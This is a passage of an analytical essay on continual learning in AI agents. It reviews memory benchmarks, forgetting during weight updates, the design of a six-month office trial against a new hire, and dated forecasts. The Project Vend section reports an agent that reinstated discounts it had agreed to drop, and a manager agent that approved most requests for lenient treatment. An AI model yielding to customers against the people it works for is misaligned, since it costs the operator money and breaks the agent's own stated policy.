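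The harness may also summarize the history to save space, which is how Claude Code lost the reason for Patel's optimization. Small losses add up if this happens often. Suppose the harness summarizes twice a day over 20 working days, and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given correction. The correction then has a 13% chance of surviving all 40 summaries, or 67% if each summary has a 99% chance of keeping it. The real chances are probably higher, since a correction that looked important enough to keep once is likely to look important again.

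Finally, as the memory store grows, the agent has to find each correction among more records. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking the same questions with a store of 100 work records and with one of about 500. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 45.9% for the best simple retrieval method, which looks up passages similar to the question, and from 69.9% to 68.7% when OpenAI's Codex searched the records as files. These drops are surprisingly small for a fivefold increase, but the systems' only task was to search the records for answers. Codex took about three minutes per question, and an agent busy with other work may not search at all.

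A tester can therefore run 28 days of simulated work in an afternoon, as long as the agent gets the same tasks, summaries and notes as it would over 28 real days. The report of a retention test should give the number of each along with the number of days, because "retained after 28 days" means very little if the agent handled three emails in that time. The tester also has to freeze the model version, as when measuring a learning curve.

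### How much text six months produces

Whether an agent could avoid forgetting by keeping everything in its input depends on what "everything" includes. The estimate below assumes 130 working days and four tokens for every three words. The daily quantities are guesses about an office worker who writes a lot.

| Material | Assumed amount per day | Tokens per day | Tokens in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
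| Corrections | 5, of 60 words each | 400 | 52,000 |
| All messages sent and received | 120, of 75 words each | 12,000 | 1.6 million |
| Transcripts of meetings | 2 hours, at 150 words a minute | 24,000 | 3.1 million |
| The agent's records of its own work | 5 tasks, of 40,000 to 230,000 tokens each | 200,000 to 1.15 million | 26 to 150 million |

The sizes of the work records come from benchmarks. Task records in *MemoryArena* are a little over 40,000 tokens long, while those from the web agents in *LongMemEval-V2* average about 230,000.

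Six months of messages would overflow a one-million-token context window and fill most of a two-million-token one, the upper end of Transformer's range for January 2026. Meetings would overflow both, and the work records would fill the larger window 13 to 75 times over. But the 650 corrections would take up only about 5% of the smaller window, so an agent could keep them all word for word.

A shortage of space is therefore a poor explanation for forgetting corrections. An agent has to recognize a correction, which is hard when the boss rewrites a paragraph without comment. It then has to notice which of the 650 rules applies to the invoice it is processing.

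### Stability and plasticity in Continual Learning Bench

Continual Learning Bench divides normalized gain into stability and plasticity, which is relevant to whether agents keep feedback, though the benchmark doesn't retest old corrections after a delay. A stage is a part of a task stream in which conditions stay the same, such as the questions before the database migration.

stability = share of tasks that open a stage × average gain on those tasks ÷ room for improvement

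plasticity = share of all other tasks × average gain on those tasks ÷ room for improvement

Stability and plasticity are divided by the same room for improvement as the normalized gain, so they add up to it. Suppose an invented stream has 20 tasks in four stages and 0.60 of room for improvement. If the agent gains 0.15 on average on the four opening tasks (20% of the stream) and 0.30 on the other 16 (80%), its stability is 0.2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 5% and its plasticity is 0.8 × 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 40%.

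Plasticity covers four times as many tasks as stability, so an agent that gained 0.30 on every task would still have 10% stability and 40% plasticity. The figures can show that one system is more stable than another on the same stream, but not that a system is more plastic than stable.

Asawa and colleagues found that the notepad system on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable gains but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and full history on GPT-5.4 had almost no stability. They gained mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions and did worse when the conditions changed. A plausible reason for the difference between notes and full history is that notes tend to state general lessons, which can still apply after a change, while the most recent cases in a full history have the most influence.

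In one case from the furniture sales stream, an agent let recent feedback override older knowledge. After a score of 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for five years. After the next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated the same product, and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. Both times, it set aside plenty of older evidence about the New York market because of a single year's result.

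Asawa and colleagues report a stability of 13.5% on the radio stream for Claude Opus 4.7 with full history and 9% for Codex, although the two had similar overall gains. But by the formula above, stability on this stream could not exceed about 4%, because only three of the 90 scans open a stage. The 13.5% is probably the gain on those opening scans before multiplying by their share of the stream.

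The opening tasks also test whether old experience helps under new conditions, which is closer to transfer than to retention. Measuring retention would require returning the stream to its original conditions after a long interval and comparing the agent's performance with its own earlier performance.

### Tests that ask and tests that require action

Most memory benchmarks give a system a long history and then ask questions about it. LongMemEval, from 2025, has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, with histories of 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens. According to *When Does Memory Help?*, the questions test whether a system can extract facts, combine them across sessions, reason about time, keep up with changed facts and decline to answer when it should. Current memory systems score close to the maximum on tests of this kind, according to He and colleagues.

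The second version is much closer to office work. Wu and colleagues wrote 451 questions based on the records of web agents that had worked on customized websites, including a shop's administration pages and an office service system. The records run to 115 million tokens. The questions cover the site's layout, how it changes after an action, the steps of common jobs, recurring traps, and assumptions that hold on other sites but not on this one. Without the records, the best model tested answered only 14.1% of the questions correctly.

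The memory system takes in the records one by one and then, for each question, returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. A fixed small model writes the answer from that evidence, which isolates the quality of the search. The best system, a coding agent with instructions and tools for searching the records, averaged 72.5%. Codex without these additions scored 69.3%, and the strongest simple retrieval method scored 48.5%.

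The recurring traps are the closest thing in this test to a correction, and questions about them were much harder than the others. With the smaller store, the best system correctly answered 82% of questions about page layout and 48% of trap questions. Even when Wu and colleagues gave Codex only the records that held the answers, it got 99% of the layout questions and 52% of the trap questions, so the difficulty is not only in finding the right record. The percentages suggest that there are only about 29 trap questions, which is too few to rank the systems, but the gap between the two types of question is too large to be luck.

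*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested learning from feedback more directly. It used 11 existing datasets of legal, academic and general tasks, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user wrote criticism of the system's answers to practice tasks, and could also click "like", "dislike" or "copy". Human judges had trouble telling its criticism from criticism that people wrote. The system then did different tasks of the same kinds, which measures transfer in the sense used for the retention test.

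Memory usually helped, but none of the three specialized memory systems consistently beat plain retrieval over the stored text. On tasks with a short request and a long answer, the model did better with no memory. Ai and colleagues argue that systems such as Mem0 treat everything they store as a fact to look up, like "the client's head office is in Lyon". Feedback such as "your last summary was too technical" is advice about how to work. It may matter most for a summary on a different subject, so searching for similar text is a poor way to find it. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a stronger model might make better use of the same feedback.

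*Mem2ActBench* (2026) argues that most memory tests emphasize storing and finding information over deciding what to retrieve and how to apply it. It tests whether agents can work out a requirement from past conversations and put it into a correct tool call. *MemoryArena* tests memory within longer jobs. Its 701 tasks average about seven linked subtasks, each in a separate session. An agent might buy six products that have to be compatible, plan a group trip as more travelers join, narrow down a web search, or work through the steps of a mathematical proof.

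GPT-5-mini with its full history completed only 16% of tasks, averaged across task types. With each of five dedicated memory systems, it completed 12% to 14%, and with the best retrieval system, 20%. No agent completed a single group trip. Memory helped with long web searches, where a keyword search of past sessions raised the success rate from 6% to 28%.

One mistake can ruin a whole task, so low scores here don't all come from bad memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of individual purchases right but 12% of complete bundles. If an agent had an independent 79% chance of getting each purchase right, it would complete 24% of six-purchase bundles.

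He et al. tried to separate remembering information from using it by putting the correct results of all earlier subtasks, and a short guide to the work, into the agent's input. The success rate rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, but only from 6% to 11% in web search and from 0% to 5% in travel planning. They conclude that agents often fail to use information they have. That is probably right, but some of these tasks may be too hard for GPT-5-mini, since each traveler's plan has 30 slots to fill. Researchers could check this with a further run that includes the relevant requirement in each request. If the agent then succeeded, its earlier failures would be failures to use memory. Any task it still failed would be too hard for it to be useful as a memory test.

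*Harness the Memory* (2026) ran into this limit when it tested Qwen3-8B on the travel tasks. Every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with credit for partly correct plans, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. A retention test likewise requires an agent that can follow each correction right after hearing it. Otherwise, a failure on day 28 isn't evidence that the agent forgot it.

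### What weight updates can erase

An agent whose weights change might learn a firm's invoice rules but get worse at arithmetic, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Testers check for this by scoring the model on unrelated benchmarks before and after training, and on the new material after training.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights, updating the weights after each fact. They compared three methods: changing all the weights, training a small extra set with LoRA, and their own method, which changes only a few entries in a large memory inside the model.

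That memory has a million slots, and the model reads a small number of them for each token. Some slots help with general things such as grammar, so changing them would do widespread damage. The method counts how often the model reads each slot for a new fact and for ordinary text, then updates only the 500 slots most specific to the fact.

Performance on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% when finetuning changed all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning. These are relative drops, so a model that started at 20 points would end at about 2, 6 and 18. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with the sparse method as with the other two. The sparse method also used a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, but Lin and colleagues report that it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used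 the same one.

A forgetting score is of little use without a learning score, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore tried many settings and plotted learning against forgetting. Transformer made a related criticism of Google's Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. It noted that Google's tests showed less forgetting but didn't measure whether the model could acquire new skills in real settings. A later study, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added sparse memory to existing models and again found minimal forgetting. Changing all the weights, by contrast, severely damaged performance on school mathematics problems.

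Learning trivia facts is very different from learning a skill. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) trained one model on three different skills in turn, using the teacher-and-student method that Patel favors, except that the teacher sees an expert's demonstration instead of a long work session. The model learned each skill without losing the earlier ones or its unrelated abilities. In an experiment like this, the tester scores every skill after every stage. Here are invented results for a model that forgets a little.

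| After training on | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| A | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 65% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 72% | 65% |

Skill A is now ten points below its level just after training, and skill B is three points below, for an average loss of 6.5 points. A reader who saw only the final row would miss this loss, because every skill is still well above where it started.

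Self-distillation still requires a trade-off between stability and plasticity. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, describes the original method as the most plastic option, because it trains the student to fully match the teacher's probabilities. The follow-up lets the trainer set a target that is less influenced by the teacher.

For an agent at work, the unrelated benchmarks should include its employer's old corrections. Testers should rerun these benchmarks and the safety tests after every update. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier tests may no longer be valid.

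### Simulated weeks and real ones

None of these benchmarks follows an agent through weeks of real use. *LongMemEval-V2* replays old records, *MemoryBench* simulates its users, and *MemoryArena* divides a designed task into sessions. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their streams are shorter than the periods employers may care about, but say longer ones would cost more and be harder to validate. The weight-updating experiments use prepared facts, documents or demonstrations.

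Agents have worked in real settings for weeks. One ran a small shop and later stopped following advice it had accepted. But such a trial measures retention only if someone plans the corrections and follow-up tests in advance. A simulation can provide enough work, but it is harder to simulate a manager who contradicts herself, or who gives only part of a correction in a meeting and assumes everyone already knows the rest.

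## Running a six-month workplace trial against a new employee

A real office already has such a manager, as well as colleagues to ask, undocumented software and customers who complain. A trial there can therefore test the continual learning objection as stated. Patel compares an AI with a person after six months in the job, so the trial needs a new employee, six months, and a way to tell how much of the agent's performance comes from its experience.

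### Three workers and one supervisor

Suppose the job is answering suppliers' queries about invoices. The queries arrive every day, most take under an hour, and an expert can tell afterward whether the answer was right. Three workers share them. The first is an agent that keeps its persistent state for the whole six months. The second has the same model and harness but loses its state every night. The third is a newly hired person with ordinary qualifications.

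Benchmarks usually wipe the stateless agent's memory before every task. Wiping it each night suits this trial better, because Patel accepts that models learn within a session. The performance gap between the two agents then reflects only learning that carries over from one day to the next.

The wipe is harder in an office because business has to go on. If the firm restored all its files every night, the reset agent would have no record of yesterday's payments. A workable rule is to give the reset agent each morning what a temp would find, including the supplier records, the handbook and the open queries, but not either agent's notes, saved programs or chat history. Each agent also needs its own folder, or the reset agent will read advice that the other one left in a shared document.

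The trial then runs as follows.

1. Write down the pass mark, the grading checklist and the method of analysis before the first query.
2. Let software assign each query at random, separately for each type of query, so that nobody can save the hard ones for a favorite.
3. Give all three workers the same handbook, the same access to systems and the same colleagues to ask.
4. Have one supervisor correct all three under one rule, such as reviewing five answers from each worker per week and every answer that draws a complaint.
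5. Log the supervisor's minutes with a timer, along with wages, computing costs and any hours that engineers spend.
6. After the trial, have outside graders score the first version of every answer.

The supervisor can't give all three the same comments, since they will make different mistakes, but she can follow the same rule for giving feedback. The feedback should also resemble what employees get. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a software company's support staff, whose managers met each worker once a week to review several recent conversations. Managers could cover only a small fraction of the work, and they might tell someone to be quicker without explaining how. An agent that improves when an expert comments on every answer within a minute has had feedback that few employees ever receive.

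Graders should not know who wrote an answer or when. The tester therefore removes names and timestamps, puts the answers into one format, and shuffles the months together so that a grader who gets stricter over time doesn't distort the learning curve. Graders may still recognize an AI's prose, so the tester can ask them to guess who wrote each answer. If they are right much more often than one time in three, a second group can grade only the facts, such as the amount and the payment date.

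### How many queries the trial needs

Suppose that in the sixth month the reset agent gets 40% of its queries wrong and the agent with memory gets 25% wrong. A trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Testing at the 5% level means that if there is no real difference, chance will produce an apparent one in 5% of trials. With error rates p₁ and p₂, and p̄ for their average, the number of queries for each worker is

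n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a difference between error rates of 40% and 25%, the trial needs 3.41 ÷ 0.0225, or about 152 queries per arm. These all have to come from the sixth month, because the agent was still learning during earlier queries. If memory cuts errors by only half as much, to 32.5%, the trial needs about 640 queries per arm.

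The formula assumes that the results of different queries are independent, but within one office they are connected. If the agent writes down something wrong about credit notes in the second week, it may get every query about them wrong for months, and 30 of those errors would be one mistake counted 30 times. The hire's results are also connected, because they all depend on one person, who may be unusually quick.

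Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of queries per arm in each workplace. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within one workplace are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Random assignment cancels anything that affects all three workers equally, such as a bad handbook, so ρ reflects only what is left, such as a gifted hire or a corrupted note. Nobody can know ρ before a pilot, so the requirement below uses a guess of 0.05.

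| Workplaces | Queries per arm in each workplace | Total per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
| 8 | 361 | 2,888 |
| 10 | 61 | 610 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 |

When ρ is 0.05, queries from one office can't provide more information than 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 independent queries, however many the office supplies. A firm that runs the trial in a single office for six months will learn a lot about that office and that hire, but almost nothing about agents and employees in general. If ρ is 0.10, the trial needs at least 16 workplaces.

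The support company had the same problem. It first tested an AI assistant in a seven-week randomized pilot with 50 workers, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered too small to analyze separately. Their main analysis accounted for the correlation between each worker's results in different months.

### How fast people improve

The same study gives some idea of how much the new employee would improve. It covers three million chats by 5,179 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small businesses with their software. The company assigned chats at random, which makes workers comparable. Those who never got the AI assistant resolved about 2.0 problems an hour at first and about 2.5 after eight to ten months. If they improved steadily, about two-thirds of that gain would come within a six-month trial, making a worker about 17% more productive than at the start.

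The human slope is less certain than these figures suggest. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) summarizes the same study with a chart described as showing workers starting near 1.75 and reaching about 2.6 after ten months, a rise of almost half. The full paper is the safer source, but a pass mark based on the human slope would be about twice as strict using one source as using the other.

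Some of the rise may also come from turnover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-center workers leave each year, and if the weaker ones leave first, the average rises even if nobody improves. At a steady rate, 37% of hires would be gone after six months, so a trial that needs 20 workers at the end should start with about 32 and include results for those who left.

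The number of problems resolved per hour is also the wrong measure for an agent, which can work faster than any person from its first day. The share of problems solved is fairer, but these workers already solved 82% on average. The trial needs a job in which newcomers often fail, or there will be little room for anyone to improve.

The tester also has to decide whether the hire may use AI. Support workers who had the AI assistant from their first day were resolving 2.5 issues an hour within two months, and more than 3 after five months. An employer would probably compare the agent with a person who has such tools, and this evidence suggests that person would be much harder to match than Patel's video editor working alone.

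Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" because they can't tell whether workers with the assistant were learning or just following its suggestions. Outages gave them a partial check. When the assistant was down, workers who had used it for three months still handled chats faster than before they had it, although the estimates are noisy and the outages were not random. The published version, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), reports an average productivity gain of 15% from the assistant.

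A field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), likewise gave AI to human customer service workers. The AI improved their interactions with customers but not how well they resolved problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers. Both studies are useful models for running an experiment in a working office, but in each, people did the job with AI help. Neither compares an agent that keeps its experience with one that loses it.

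Continual Learning Bench would be a cheaper source of human learning curves, but the planned human baselines had not appeared on Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard by late November 2026. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa said that designing the tasks had given the team some intuition for what to expect from a newcomer and from someone with years of experience. That intuition helps with task design but can't replace measured human scores.

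A human baseline is difficult even with volunteers, because the tester can't erase what a person has learned. To get a stateless human score on 40 database questions, the tester would need 40 newcomers to answer one question each. In the workplace trial, the tester can get something similar by staggering the start dates. If some hires join in the first month and others in the fifth, the tester can compare the two groups in the sixth month on queries from the same weeks.

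### What can fake or hide learning

The reset agent works through the same six months as the agent with memory, so a change that helps both equally does not affect the gap between them. A change can mislead the firm if it helps one agent more than the other, or if the firm never ran the reset agent and mistakes the change's effect for learning.

The most obvious confound is a model upgrade, which in the fourth month would make the agent's curve jump even if the agent had learned nothing. The reset agent would jump too, but perhaps not by the same amount, because a new model may also make better use of old notes. According to Asawa, Anthropic found that Fable outperformed Opus and Sonnet on Continual Learning Bench when each managed its own memory, but he didn't say how much of the advantage was gain.

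The firm should therefore fix the model version by contract. It should also run the same 50 old queries through a fresh copy every week, since a sudden change in the score would reveal an unannounced update. If an upgrade is unavoidable, the tester can run the old and new models on the same queries, each with and without the accumulated notes. A firm that gets a better model every few months may not care much whether the last one was learning, but improvements from the developer don't show what agents learn from their own work.

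Engineers who edit the harness cause a similar problem. They read the logs, see the agent repeat a mistake, and add an instruction. This can make the agent's performance curve rise even if the agent has learned nothing. If both agents get the instruction, it can also hide learning, because it gives the reset agent what the other had already worked out for itself. The remedy is to lock the harness except for emergencies, record who changed what, and rerun a sample of late queries with the original version. Programs and instructions that the agent writes for itself are part of its persistent state, so they stay.

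The mix of tasks changes during the year, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the month to account for events such as tax season. Random assignment keeps the three workers comparable within a month, but each worker's curve from January to June still includes seasonal effects. To account for this, the tester can hold back some of January's queries, change the names and amounts, and mix them into June's.

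The supervisor is the hardest factor to control for, because she learns too. By the sixth month she knows which details the agent needs and which of its answers to distrust. She may even paste a page of standing instructions into the reset agent's input every morning, which would replace some of the memory it lost. The log should show any such pasting, but the best check on the supervisor's learning is to bring in a new supervisor, an experienced manager who knows the work but has never used the agent. Each supervisor then works with both a fresh copy and the experienced agent. The error rates below are invented.

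| | Fresh agent | Experienced agent |
|---|---|---|
| New supervisor | 41% | 36% |
| Original supervisor | 30% | 25% |

Over the six months, errors fell by 16 points, from 41% to 25%. The agent's experience accounts for 5 of those points and the supervisor's experience for the other 11. Without the swap, the firm would have credited the agent with all 16. The human hires should change supervisors as well, since a new boss may also increase a person's errors.

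### An uncontrolled trial in a lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* shows what happens when these changes occur together. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the nickname Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had tools for keeping notes because the full history would not fit in its context window.

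Claudius got plenty of feedback from its shrinking balance and its customers. It took up some suggestions quickly, announcing a "Custom Concierge" service when an employee proposed taking pre-orders for specialty goods. Other feedback had no effect. Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that employees could take the same drink for free from an adjacent fridge.

The clearest example was Claudius's 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic concluded that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes".

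This fits the continual learning objection, but it isn't clear that Claudius forgot anything. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. An agent that remembers its own rule but gives in to the next customer behaves the same as one that has forgotten it. Asking a copy of Claudius what its discount policy was, as in the retention test, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

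The shop did much better in the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described in December. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had replaced the model with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had rewritten the instructions using what they learned in the first phase. They had also added a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that always displayed each item's cost, and two more agents to act as chief executive and merchandise designer. Anthropic says it kept changing the setup throughout.

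One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which seems right, but people noticed the mistakes and wrote the procedure. The customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

The second phase is good evidence that a team of people can improve an agent by watching it work. It provides little evidence about whether Claudius improved from its own experience, because nobody ran the new setup without the old notes. Anthropic could have sent each customer's request to a second copy of Claudius without the notes and compared the prices the two quoted.

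The results for Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, show how a narrow measure can mislead. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. A trial that counted only discounts would have made Cash look very successful, but Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of it.

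### What counts as matching a person

An agent can match the new hire's rate of improvement, final performance or total cost, and these are different standards. In this invented example, the agent and the new hire each answer 200 queries in the sixth month. The cost includes the employee's pay or the agent's computing, the supervisor's time at $60 an hour, and $20 to repair each wrong answer.

| Worker | Errors, month 1 | Errors, month 6 | Supervision, month 6 | Cost per correct answer |
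|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hire | 40% | 25% | 5 hours | $42 |
| Agent A | 24% | 24% | 10 hours | $14 |
| Agent B | 60% | 42% | 20 hours | $30 |
| Agent C | 40% | 25% | 100 hours | $51 |

Agent A learns nothing, but it ends slightly ahead of the hire at a third of the cost. This could realistically happen, since Patel grants in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models may start above the average person at many tasks. Agent B improves by more points than the hire but still makes far too many mistakes. Agent C matches the hire's rate of improvement and level of performance, but only because someone spends more than half of every working day supervising it.

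According to the continual learning objection, agents can't replace employees soon because they don't build up skill from their own work. A firm that replaced its clerk with Agent A would contradict that conclusion but not the premise about learning, while Agent B would contradict only the premise. People arguing about a trial's result could easily both be right, which is a good reason to choose the standard before the trial.

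The choice of scale also affects whether Agent B or the hire appears to have learned more. B's errors fell by 18 points and the hire's by 15, but B eliminated 30% of its errors while the hire eliminated 37.5%. Comparing proportions seems fairer when starting levels differ, and it is the same calculation as normalized gain.

A finding of "no significant difference" from the hire doesn't count as a match, because a small enough trial will find no significant difference between almost any two workers. The tester has to set a margin and show that the agent is no worse than the hire by that much. If both have a true error rate of 25%, ruling out a five-point deficit with 80% power, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes 928 independent queries per arm. At a ρ of 0.05, that means at least 47 workplaces. A ten-point margin takes 232 independent queries per arm, which 20 workplaces could supply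 with 27 queries per arm in each. Comparing slopes takes more data than comparing levels, because each slope is itself the difference between two error rates. To detect that one worker's error rate fell from 40% to 25% while another's stayed at 40%, the trial needs about 320 independent queries per arm in the first month and again in the sixth.

A reasonable pass mark would have three parts. In the sixth month, the agent with memory must make clearly fewer errors than the reset agent, and its error rate must be within ten percentage points of the hire's. Over the whole trial, it must also take no more of the supervisor's time than the hire did. The first part tests whether the agent learned, and the other two test whether that learning is useful to an employer. The ten-point margin is a judgment call, and a critic might insist on five. Both sides should agree on the margin before the first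 query, because after six months each will know which margin would support its view.

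## Forecasts that put a date on learning on the job

Almost no one who has forecast when AI agents will learn on the job first decided what test result would count as success. Some forecasters gave both a probability and a deadline, some gave only one, and Dario Amodei gave neither. The main forecasts follow, in order of deadline.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
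| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken | By June 2025 | Reliable computer use, good enough to do a person's taxes | None given | End of 2026 |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | None given | End of 2026 |
| Patel | December 2025 | AI companies release something they call continual learning | "Probably" | End of 2026 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does his small firm's taxes from start to finish | 50% | 2028 |
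| Daniel Kokotajlo | Mid-2025 | Continual learning of the kind Patel describes | 50% | End of 2028 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | "May" | 2030 to 2035 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 50% | 2032 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Mid-2025 | Automated AI research arrives before AI matches the best human learners | "Probably" | None |
| Amodei | August 2025 | Continual learning turns out to be easier than it seems | None given | None |

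### Why Patel said 2032 and Kokotajlo said 2028

The tax task in Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay requires an AI to find receipts on various websites, email people for missing invoices, fill out the form and file it, all "as well as a competent general manager could in a week". Patel thought AI's computer use in 2025 was about as advanced as its language ability had been with GPT-2, which came out four years before GPT-4. He saw no obvious way to build learning on the job into current models. But GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, so another seven years seemed to him long enough for someone to find a way.

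These are rough analogies, and Patel said his probability distributions were very wide. He also expected the chance of AGI in any given year to fall sharply after 2030, because companies can't keep increasing their training compute more than fourfold a year. Even odds on 2032 therefore leave a substantial chance of a much later date.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he and Patel barely disagreed about taxes. He expected a "superhuman coder" in early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. Their only serious disagreement was about learning. Kokotajlo argued that superhuman coders would speed up research on algorithms until AI did all of it, which would speed up the research further. An innovation that seems due in 2032 would then come later in 2028.

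This would require research to run at about five times its normal pace for most of 2028. About two and a half of the seven years that Patel allowed would have passed by early 2028, so the remaining four and a half years of ordinary progress would have to fit into the rest of that year.

Kokotajlo expected learning to arrive gradually, though. In *AI 2027*, developers retrain their model every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. He described the early 2027 version as "janky" and expected more elegant methods to replace it around the middle of the year.

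### Whether automated research needs a good learner

In December 2025, Patel answered Kokotajlo's argument by saying that a system without a child's ability to learn is unlikely to work out how learning should be done. He thought at the time that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively but researchers are still improving.

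Greenblatt had already given reasons to expect the opposite order. He thinks AI research will probably be fully automated before AI matches the best people in sample efficiency (how much a learner gets out of each example). Companies can work around poor sample efficiency by building many practice environments, using enormous amounts of compute where feedback is scarce, and training a model once before deploying many copies. These methods wouldn't help much with learning the habits of a single office, but they might be enough to produce a good AI researcher.

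Kokotajlo forecasts the same order of events, but Greenblatt didn't claim that human-level learning would follow within the year. Greenblatt put his median for "things going crazy" at roughly 2032 but gave no date for learning itself.

The evidence since then mostly favors Greenblatt's order. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast piece *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and said most of the improvement in models came from more and better data. He estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. If he is right, AI became much more useful for research without learning much more efficiently in training.

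In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He said he hadn't believed this a couple of months earlier.

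Patel was persuaded mainly by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in the field, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better, because an AI company mostly wants a recipe that measurably improves its models, while mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

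He also cites METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This supports the argument, but it is well short of the fivefold acceleration in the calculation above, and it covers only well-scoped tasks at one company.

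For learning on the job, the harder question is what the automated researchers would try to improve. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel discusses Cindy Wu's argument that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. But with the right harness, GPT-6 Astra already beats the human baseline on most ARC-AGI-3 levels, and in the same discussion Patel says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". An AI can evidently do very well on short unfamiliar games and still be unable to learn his editor's job.

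His own Dwarkesh Podcast essay from June 2026 supports the same conclusion. He argued there that models improve quickly only where developers can run thousands of attempts against an exact copy of the task, and nobody can replay six months in an office a thousand times. His best answer to this objection is that learning methods tend to work on problems beyond the one they were built for. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and first developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple code. A method that automated researchers develop on simulated task streams might likewise work in offices. That seems plausible, but someone would still have to test it in an office, and faster research would not shorten a six-month trial.

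Patel's November forecast seems to imply that his 2032 date is too late. But that forecast is about expert ability, which an AI could have on its first day without learning anything from its own work. His June essay had also sketched what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. An agent would work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up, and the developer's training process would then move what it had learned into the base model's weights. He gave no probability for this.

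Kokotajlo's dates have moved forward too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted in late November, he said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects that AIs will stop using data inefficiently fairly quickly after that and will learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. He didn't give a separate probability for that step.

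Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the other side. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that automated research would set off such a runaway acceleration within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Yet he expects AI to be capable of beating any video game on Steam, a large online games store, in 2027. He evidently doesn't think that mastering new games quickly means AI will soon be able to do everyone's job.

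### Long memory and the first day on the job

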